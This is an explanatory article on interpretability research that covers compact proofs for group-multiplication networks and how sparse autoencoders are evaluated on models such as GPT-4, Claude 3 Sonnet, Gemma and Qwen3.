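| From y, if y moves the object in place 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| From x, if x moves the object here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If y moves the object to the place from which x fills place 1, the two numbers cancel and the neuron is silent. If their sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. If their sum is negative, ReLU sets it to zero and the neuron is silent. Of the 25 combinations, 5 cancel, 10 make the neuron fire and 10 leave it silent even though the object does not end up in place 1. According to Stander and colleagues, extra neurons with different values make up for these missed cases. Knowing which of the 25 possible moves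 took place is enough to identify the answer.

"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" claims to "completely reverse engineer" the network. Of 128 networks trained on S5, 126 kept the same accuracy after every neuron that didn't follow the coset pattern was removed. The paper also argues that the output scores resemble sums of matrix diagonals only because these sums are large when the permutations being compared share many cosets. Output weights had an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons for the same coset, but −0.2% between neurons that only belonged to related subgroups. The matrix explanation doesn't account for this difference, since many of theneurons in the second group used the same matrices.

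### Turning an explanation into a proof

Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. At the other extreme, guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging explanations by the compact proofs they allow between these extremes. A better explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation, a guarantee closer to the true accuracy, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for assessing both accuracy and simplicity.

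Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The table shows three of the 102 proof strategies, with averages over all the networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
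| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use the patterns within each | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers we would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation were right. This is one way to gauge how specific an explanation is. Proofs that required less computation generally left less unexplained but gave weaker guarantees.

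For whatever the explanation omits, a proof has to assume the most damaging value possible, which makes it a much harsher test than resampling ablation. Wu and colleagues applied this idea to group multiplication in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), using four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the best wrong one.
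3. Use the differences between the two networks to calculate how far the real network could fall short of that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible shortfall. The real network must answer these correctly.

Suppose the margin is 10. If the real network can fall short of that by at most 6, its answer is certainly right. If it could fall short by 12, the input counts as a failure in the proof, even if the network gets it right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it only makes the idealised network less like the real one.

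### What the earlier explanations left open

Wu and colleagues identified several gaps in the coset explanation. It doesn't specify which numbers the network uses. Many sets of numbers would cancel in the right cases, but some would also nearly cancel in the wrong ones, and a network that used those would perform badly. The explanation also puts few constraints on the output weights and omits the bias, which is large in practice. The matrix explanation treats the ReLU step as a black box, much as the 2023 account of modular addition did.

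The missing information was mostly about how the neurons relate to one another. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, all the neurons in a circuit use the same set of numbers. In a circuit based on the 4 × 4 matrices, they might all use the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from the earlier example. Each of the 25 pairs of starting and finishing places has one neuron, or a few that act as one. When that neuron fires, it lowers the score of every answer that makes the move from that starting place to that finishing place.

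Leaving aside the amounts that all answers receive equally, the score of an answer z is then

score of z = −sum over starting places j of ReLU(a[x⁻¹(z(j))] − a[y(j)])

Here a[k] is the number for place k, and y(j) is the place to which y moves the object from place j. Under the answer z, that object finishes in place z(j), which x fills from place x⁻¹(z(j)). For the right answer, y(j) and x⁻¹(z(j)) are the same place, so every term is zero. For a wrong answer, the five differences still add up to zero, because each of the five numbers is added once and subtracted once. If the numbers are all different, at least one difference is positive, and it lowers the score. ReLU can therefore discard the negative sums without harm, provided that all the neurons use the same numbers.

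Suppose a wrong answer mixes up the two objects that y has moved to places 1 and 3. One difference is 4 − 0 and the other is 0 − 4, so ReLU keeps the first and the answer loses 4 points. The loss depends only on how the answer differs from the right one, whatever x and y are, so the idealised network has the same margin on all 14,400 inputs. One run is enough to find it.

The general version of this explanation replaces the five places with any small set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. For rearrangements of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. This solved a puzzle from the 2023 paper, in which networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs only 5 vectors, and so at least 5² = 25 neurons. The rarer kind needs 10 vectors, and so at least 100 neurons, which is most of the layer.

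Wu and colleagues found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in the individual neurons of every network they examined, so the two earlier teams had each described something real. A neuron with both patterns has the form that the new explanation requires, but neither earlier explanation specified how the neurons must be coordinated.

### Guarantees for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and calculated a guaranteed accuracy for each one. With the coset explanation, this was 0% every time. The idealised networks built from the explanation had positive margins, but their possible differences from the real networks were larger than those margins. The explanation doesn't cover the bias, so the researchers ran this test on networks trained without one, and the result was still 0%.

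They did not report a separate figure for the matrix explanation. In their abstract, they report only that explanations from previous work gave no nontrivial guarantee. A proof based on matrices would presumably have to check the ReLU step by running it on every pair, which a compact proof is meant to avoid.

The new explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, but few networks were near the average. Roughly half had a guarantee close to 100%, and most of the rest had 0%. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that 45 of the networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways:

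- In some, the neurons in a circuit didn't all use the same set of numbers. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.
- In others, some of the required pairs had no neuron. The researchers speculated that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%. They account for 50.4 percentage points of the overall average (0.55 × 91.7%), so the 45 that did not fit contributed almost nothing to it.

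The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every input. It was only about three times faster because the group is small. The time needed to test every input grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time needed for the proof grows with its square. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the time spent fitting the explanation to each network, so the proof is faster only once someone has the explanation. One step of the fitting was fragile, and the researchers repeated it several times and kept the version with the best guarantee, which doesn't make the guarantee less valid.

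### Interventions that fit more than one explanation

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset explanation by experiment. They altered their networks in ways for which it predicts particular results, and the predictions were right. They wrote that they became confident in the explanation only after these experiments. For example, swapping the left and right input weights should ruin performance, because the two sides record different cosets. Reversing the signs of both sets of weights should do no harm, because numbers that cancelled before will still cancel.

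Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Such networks can't use the coset algorithm. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains just zero. Yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction:

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
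| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The absolute-value result had seemed especially telling. Replacing ReLU with a different function reduced the loss on S5 from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which Stander and colleagues called a very strange property that the matrix explanation does not predict. But the loss also fell in the modulo 53 networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues pointed out that

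ReLU(t) = ½t + ½|t|

In the S5 circuit, the ½t parts of the ReLUs add up to zero across the neurons, so only the ½|t| parts affect the answer. Replacing ReLU with |t| doubles the effect of those parts, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

The interventions succeeded, but this is weak evidence for the coset explanation, because networks with a different mechanism pass the same tests. Failure could have counted against the explanation. Stander and colleagues had warned that more than one theory can fit the same observations, though they had hoped interventions would show which theory was right.

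### How much a guarantee proves

A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence. It covers every input and requires the real network's weights to be close to those the explanation predicts, so a network with a very different mechanism would be unlikely to get one. Wu and colleagues regard a guarantee of 0% as only weak evidence against an explanation, because there is no fixed procedure for turning an informal account into a proof. They acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been stricter than necessary. The 0% result therefore shows that this proof could not guarantee any accuracy from the coset explanation, but a better proof might.

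The researchers claim to understand only about half of their S5 networks. Their explanation failed for 48% of the networks trained on rearrangements of four objects and 78% of those trained on A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. They also tried to guarantee a low loss, which would cover the network's confidence as well as its choice of answer, but neither of their methods gave a meaningful limit.

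Wu and colleagues called their work only a step towards unifying the matrix and coset accounts, but a later paper, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), says the work "unified" them.

Some of the regularities now have a theoretical basis. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, under simplified training, each neuron almost always settles on a single kind of matrix. They also proved that its input and output weights become aligned, much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem holds for any finite group, but it assumes that the neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and that the network trains on every possible pair. The paper's account of how the whole set of neurons combines covers only groups in which order doesn't matter. This excludes S5, so the theorem doesn't settle why neurons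 coordinate in some S5 networks but not in others.

### Compact proofs for larger models

Researchers have not yet used compact proofs to obtain a useful guarantee for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is the most direct attempt, and it studies a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Researchers have to design most compact proofs by hand, so the team wanted to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe the activations in many layers using one shared list of features. They showed how to do this in principle, but the resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer and useless for the full model.

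One reason is that errors accumulate from layer to layer:

error limit after a layer = (largest factor by which the layer can stretch an error × previous limit) + new error in this layer

If each layer could double an error, a discrepancy of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if most errors cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues had encountered the same problem in a one-layer transformer. Their guarantee became trivial when they approximated several weight matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way.

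The new errors are also large because several features often act on the same neuron, and the proof accounts for only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 80%, but also increased the reconstruction loss by 20%. Even so, the researchers wrote that the procedure was "not yet practically applicable to large models".

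*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model until a proof is possible. The researchers replaced one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program, then adjusted the model so that it could not bypass the program. Automated solvers verified a three-connection circuit for handling quotation marks on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The result applies to the modified model, not the original GPT-2.

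The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, describes its aim in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. But it considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and sees compact proofs as a starting point for alternatives. Gross and colleagues suggest one alternative, which would estimate how unexplained errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. The results would no longer be guarantees, but they could still be useful despite small errors that usually cancel.

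## Sparse autoencoders: how much performance the reconstruction loses

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to describe whatever one part of a language model represents on any text, whereas the explanations so far each covered a single task. These descriptions often score above 90% on the usual measure, but a description can score this high even when using it makes the model perform much worse. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on OpenAI's GPT-4 that scored 98.2%. When they ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's output, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

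### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual neurons are a poor unit for explaining language models because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once.

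If that is right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the list. It takes an activation x and computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are grids of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The first line, the encoder, gives the strength of every latent, or dictionary entry. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x, but most have a strength of zero on any given input. Training minimises

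‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of latents. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions but worse reconstructions. Nothing in this formula refers to human concepts or to what the model does with the activation afterwards.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activation exactly with 3 of the first latent and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 3.5 for the first option and 2.5 for the second, so training favours the third latent alone. Training also pushes that latent's strength slightly below 5. At a strength of 4.75, the reconstruction is (2.85, 3.8) and the total loss falls from 2.5 to about 2.44. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the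 reconstruction wrong even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction.

Several newer designs avoid shrinkage. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents. With k set to 1, it could keep the third latent at its full strength of 5. Gated autoencoders select which latents are active in one step and set their strengths in another, and apply the penalty only to the first. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this design typically halved the number of active latents needed for a comparable reconstruction.

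Researchers then label the latents by looking at the text that activates them. They hope the labelled dictionary will list what the model represents at that point. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful dictionary. People should be able to interpret when each latent is active, people should be able to interpret its effects on later parts of the model, and the latents together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does.

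### The substitution test

To test the third condition, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the original activation x with the reconstruction x̂ at every position, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. This is more informative than reconstruction error alone, because the model may depend heavily on a direction that accounts for little of the variation in its activations.

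Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report the result as loss recovered, which takes as its reference the loss after ablating the whole activation, typically by setting it to zero. If the model's own loss is 3.0, the ablated loss is 12.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3, the score is (12.0 − 3.3) / (12.0 − 3.0), or 97%. But an increase of 0.3 is large for a language model. It typically lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 26%.

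Measurements of Gemma 7B, an open model, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how much the reference matters. The model had a loss of 2.54 on their test text. They zeroed either the residual stream or the output of a single MLP layer, at four depths. The table also gives the score that a hypothetical autoencoder would get at each location if it raised the model's loss by 0.1.

| Layer | Loss, residual stream zeroed | Score | Loss, MLP output zeroed | Score |
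|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.15 | 99.3% | 2.78 | 57% |
| 13 | 30.36 | 99.6% | 2.59 | −121% |
| 20 | 19.59 | 99.4% | 2.69 | 31% |
| 27 | 12.45 | 99.0% | 26.11 | 99.6% |

At the same depth, the same damage to the model can score 99.6% when compared with zeroing the residual stream, or −121% when compared with zeroing one MLP layer. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, while zeroing an MLP layer leaves the contributions of all the other components. At three of these four depths, the invented example's increase of 0.3 would be worse than zeroing the MLP layer.

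A model that treated all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary as equally likely would have a loss of 12.45. At the other three depths, zeroing the residual stream produces a higher loss than this uniform guess. Zeroing therefore has the same weakness as a reference as the shuffled labels in the parentheses experiments, because a model can recover much of the loss without using the text.

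Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged these problems in an appendix. They considered mean ablation a better-justified reference, partly because an autoencoder with almost no active latents still gets a positive score when the reference is zero ablation. They also suggested reporting the increase in loss directly, which allows comparisons between parts of a model. The choice of reference didn't affect their conclusions, because they compared autoencoders at the same place in the same model, where changing the reference only rescales the scores.

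### Three scores for the GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Three ways of scoring it give very different impressions:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | About 70–80% (estimated from a fitted formula) |
| Loss recovered, with zero ablation as the reference | 98.2% |
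| Training compute of a model with the same loss | 10% of GPT-4's |

Variance explained measures only the reconstruction:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The estimate in the table comes from a formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders. The formula uses the number of latents and the number active at once to predict the share of variance left unexplained. For 16 million latents, it gives 70% explained with 32 active and 81% with 512. These figures assume that training continued until the autoencoder stopped improving, so the true share explained could be lower. Even with an unlimited number of latents, the formula predicts that 16% to 20% of the variance would remain unexplained when 32 to 512 are active.

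Gao and colleagues report the 98.2% only in a footnote, "for completeness". In the main text, they argue that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that "even very poorly explaining the behavior can result in high scores". If zeroing it raised GPT-4's loss by 10, for example, recovering 98.2% of that increase would still leave the loss 0.18 above the original model's.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" favors training compute as the measure of this damage. A language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases, so developers can estimate how much compute would produce a model with a given loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute, so an increase in loss that looks tiny beside the effect of ablation can be equivalent to losing most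 of the training compute.

The 10% figure is a comparison of training compute, and it doesn't mean that the autoencoder explains a tenth of GPT-4. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do much of what the larger one does, and two models with the same loss can be good at different things. The figure also covers a substitution at only one layer. Its advantage is that it uses another working model as the baseline instead of one that researchers have broken.

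All three scores measure how well the latents work together, whether or not anyone can explain them. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation with one active latent at a time, yet be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It would, in effect, have a separate latent for each activation.

Bricken and colleagues had suggested a stricter test, which replaces each latent's strength with a prediction based on its explanation. They estimated that using a large language model to make these predictions for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues tried a much cheaper version on GPT-2 small, using automatically generated explanations made of short token patterns with wildcards. In the best case, GPT-2 then predicted text better than a model that looks only at the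 current token, but most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed was still unexplained. Such patterns can capture only very simple concepts, so better explanations might recover more.

### What Anthropic claimed for its dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents, and they called the paper a demonstration of an autoencoder "compellingly succeeding" at extracting interpretable features, their word for latents. They had strong evidence that the latents were easier to interpret than neurons. A blinded rater, one of the researchers, gave the median neuron a score of 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median latent a 12, which indicated a confident and consistent explanation.

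Bricken and colleagues were less certain about coverage, which they introduced as "the question we're least able to answer". Their main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%, but they advised taking the numbers "with a significant grain of salt". The reference was zero ablation of the MLP layer, which usually gives a much lower score than zero ablation of the residual stream, so the 79% can't be compared with GPT-4's 98.2%. They expected a long tail of rarer features, with each further gain in loss recovered requiring more of them. They also doubted that every latent stood for a single concept. However, they thought the 79% measured something real, because ablating or activating individual latents changed the model's predictions as the latents' labels implied.

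Anthropic's public summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, was more optimistic. It described the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science".

Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. OpenAI's researchers later reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their 16-million-latent autoencoder.

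Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the largest dictionary had latents for things that Sonnet knows. Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They looked only at the five most active latents for each name, so they may have missed some. A missing latent also doesn't prove that the reconstruction lacks the information. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

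Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. A dictionary with N latents in use had an even chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less often than once in N tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion latents in use to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The researchers had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains, and no way of knowing when they had found them all. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short", and that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Sonnet did. They described some of the obstacles as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that the main obstacle was engineering.

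Anthropic's publicity for the 2024 work emphasised its scale. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quotes the company as calling it "the first ever detailed look inside" a modern commercial model. In an information sheet, Anthropic wrote that the research had "uncovered many millions of features". Anthropic did not claim completeness in either statement, and both the paper and the publicity included the main caveat, that the dictionary was not a full inventory of Sonnet's concepts. The Decoder quotes the researchers as writing that the features "represent a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model".

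### Dictionaries since 2024

Researchers now have many more dictionaries to work with. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covered every layer of the Gemma 2 models, and other teams have released collections for the Llama and Qwen models. For one of the latest, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three Qwen3 models. They covered the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer of the two smaller models, but only the residual stream in the first nine layers of the largest, which has 8 billion parameters.

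The Alibaba team used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and leaves strengths above it unchanged. They reported variance explained and the increase in the model's loss, but did not divide that increase by the effect of an ablation. The two measures did not always change together. Allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 barely changed variance explained but generally improved the model's loss. Reconstructing the residual stream and MLP outputs raised the loss noticeably more in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, although variance explained remained substantial throughout the network.

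For attention outputs, the autoencoders with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. The researchers suggested that the larger dictionaries had split stable concepts into narrower and less consistent ones.

There is still no standard score for coverage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes a design that needs less storage, reports loss recovered relative to zero ablation, two years after researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticised that measure. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges latents in a hierarchy, reports the loss after substitution and the variance explained. It also includes an interpretability benchmark, in which a language model reads examples that activate a latent and tries to rank other examples by how strongly they activate it. The test used 200 randomly chosen latents, so it measures whether a typical latent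 has a recognisable meaning, but not how many concepts the dictionary lacks.

Gao and colleagues tried to measure missing concepts with 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. This method takes little compute and doesn't depend on an ablation, but researchers have to guess in advance which concepts the model should represent.

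*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training objective so that simple classifiers give similar results on the original activation and on the reconstruction. The paper warns that its guarantee covers only classifiers refitted to the reconstruction, and that the model's later layers, which keep their original weights, may be unable to use the same information. This caveat applies to any test that relies on refitted classifiers.

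Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic still describe their set of features as "incomplete" in the abstract of the May 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They add that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### The case for an incomplete dictionary

The strongest argument for sparse autoencoders is that many uses don't require a full list of the model's concepts. If a latent reliably responds to a concept and changing the latent has the expected effect, researchers have learned something about the model, even if the autoencoder misses many other concepts.

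One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on errors such as dividing by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no errors. When they set its activation to a strongly negative value, Sonnet ignored a real bug and gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. They suspected that other latents represent other kinds of coding errors, but this doesn't weaken the evidence about this one.

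Autoencoders can also reveal distinctions that researchers would not have thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded more to those containing readable text. A classifier trained to detect base64 would not have shown that a one-layer model makes this distinction.

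Templeton and colleagues compared some of their latents with directions found by a simpler method, subtracting the model's activations on a few examples without a concept from its activations on examples with it. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the corresponding latent worked. The comparison was small, and they cautioned that the simpler method might do better with more examples.

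He and colleagues also report that they could make Qwen3 models refuse requests by activating selected latents, found using a single example of a refusal. They counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cautiously concludes from earlier studies that such directions "can sometimes be used as actionable control handles".

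Even a single latent's label may describe only part of what the latent does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the text that activates them most strongly. For example, Sonnet's "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the latent activates more weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions, but argued that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's behaviour.

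Incompleteness matters more when researchers want to show that something is absent. Anthropic's researchers hoped dictionaries might help show whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe in use, and they found latents related to deception and power-seeking. Failing to find such a latent is much weaker evidence about whether the model represents the concept than finding one, because the largest dictionary had no identifiable latent for about 40% of the London boroughs that Sonnet could name.

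## Sparse autoencoders: what the reconstruction error contains

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error often degrades the model's performance more than random noise of the same size, and much of the error follows regular patterns. This is a reason not to treat the dictionary as a nearly complete list of what the model represents at one point in the network. Some of the error probably consists of features that the dictionary lacks. Another part stays about the same size as dictionaries grow, and the autoencoder itself may introduce it.

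### The comparison with random errors

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small that had 32 latents for every number in an activation. At each layer in turn, Gurnee replaced the activation with one of two substitutes:

1. The autoencoder's reconstruction.
2. A point at the same distance from the original activation, but in a random direction.

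Gurnee then measured how much each substitute changed the model's predictions, using the KL divergence:

KL divergence = sum over tokens of [original probability × ln(original probability / new probability)]

The KL divergence is zero if every probability stays the same, and it grows as the predictions move apart. Gurnee preferred it to the loss, which depends only on the probability given to the token that comes next. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and a substitution changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first token is correct, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

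Over 2 million tokens, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer, and raised the loss about two to four times as much.

Gurnee tested whether shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short, could explain the gap, and found that the damage came from the reconstruction's direction instead. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, had almost no effect on the predictions. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length made the damage slightly worse.

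When Gurnee replaced the activation at only one position in a text, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage at that position as a random error did. It also did more than twice as much damage at the next position, except in layer 11. The difference therefore doesn't arise only because reconstruction mistakes are similar across positions and add up, while random errors at different positions are unrelated.

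These are averages, and individual tokens varied widely. For some tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, but many others did far more. On average, reconstructions of rare tokens did no more damage than those of common ones.

### Replications and objections

The gap was much smaller for autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads. The ratio there ranged from 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the reconstruction did slightly less damage than the random point. A reader ran a similar test on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching the angle of the change instead of its distance, and found a larger exception. For the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, the random change produced a KL divergence of about 2.6, compared with 0.46 for the reconstruction. The reader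 suspected that this layer was unusually sensitive to large changes.

Another reader pointed out that shrinkage may affect some latents more than others. If an autoencoder reproduces one latent at 95% of its proper strength and another at 60%, the reconstruction points in the wrong direction, and changing its length won't fix the direction. Gurnee agreed that the length test covered only uniform shrinkage.

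A third reader thought the result might even be a good sign. Later layers respond to particular directions and may filter out small amounts in any of them as noise. In GPT-2 small, where an activation has 768 numbers, a random error of length 10 typically puts only about 0.36 along any given direction. An autoencoder that has learned the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong would concentrate its error in a few of them, making it large enough there to affect later layers. Gurnee found the argument reasonable but replied that it predicts consistently large damage, and the observed damage varied too much to fit that prediction.

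The simplest objection, which Gurnee had also suggested, was that random directions make an unfair comparison because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a model used only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in the unused dimensions and have no effect. A reconstruction error confined to the dimensions in use would do more damage, even if it contained nothing of interest.

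Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed Gurnee's gap for fully random directions, then tried more realistic ones. They took the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same pattern of variation, and moved the original activation in that direction by the same distance as the reconstruction error. At layer 6, these changes did nearly as much damage as the reconstructions. At other layers, the match was generally closer than with fully random directions but varied considerably, for reasons they could not explain.

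They used two unrelated activations because moving from the original towards another activation partly erases the original, which does extra damage. An earlier report, *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, made that mistake and now has a note expressing less confidence in some of its results.

The new comparison removes much of the reason to call the errors pathological, though they still do damage. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a combination of features. On that assumption, Lee and Heimersheim's result means that reconstruction errors do about as much damage as changes made of features the model represents. This is consistent with the errors containing real structure, but it doesn't identify any.

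### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure by trying to predict the error from the activation. They fitted a grid of weights B and an offset c, then split the error in two:

linear error = Bx + c

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − linear error

An example shows why the split is informative. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary has latents for the first two numbers but not the third. The reconstruction is (3, 4, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 2). A linear map that keeps only the third number predicts the error perfectly for every activation. But if the autoencoder also reconstructs the first number with an error that depends on which other latents are active, no linear map can fully predict that error.

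The researchers used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear predictors of the error on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. Linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict. In most layers, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error.

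Shrinkage was not the main reason. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if the linear map had only corrected for this, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the predictions and the activation was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources:

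- **Absent features**, which the model uses but the dictionary doesn't contain.
- **Dense components**, which don't break down into a few directions.
- **Introduced error**, which arises when the autoencoder gets the directions or strengths of known features wrong.

They argued that absent features and dense components account for most of the linear error, while introduced error accounts for most of the nonlinear error. To check this, they used reconstructions in place of real activations, because they knew every feature in the reconstructions. Adding noise to these inputs raised their estimate of the dense component (a correlation of 0.98), and adding noise to the outputs raised their estimate of introduced error (a correlation of 0.90). But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it relies on a model's features being arranged much like the autoencoder's latents.

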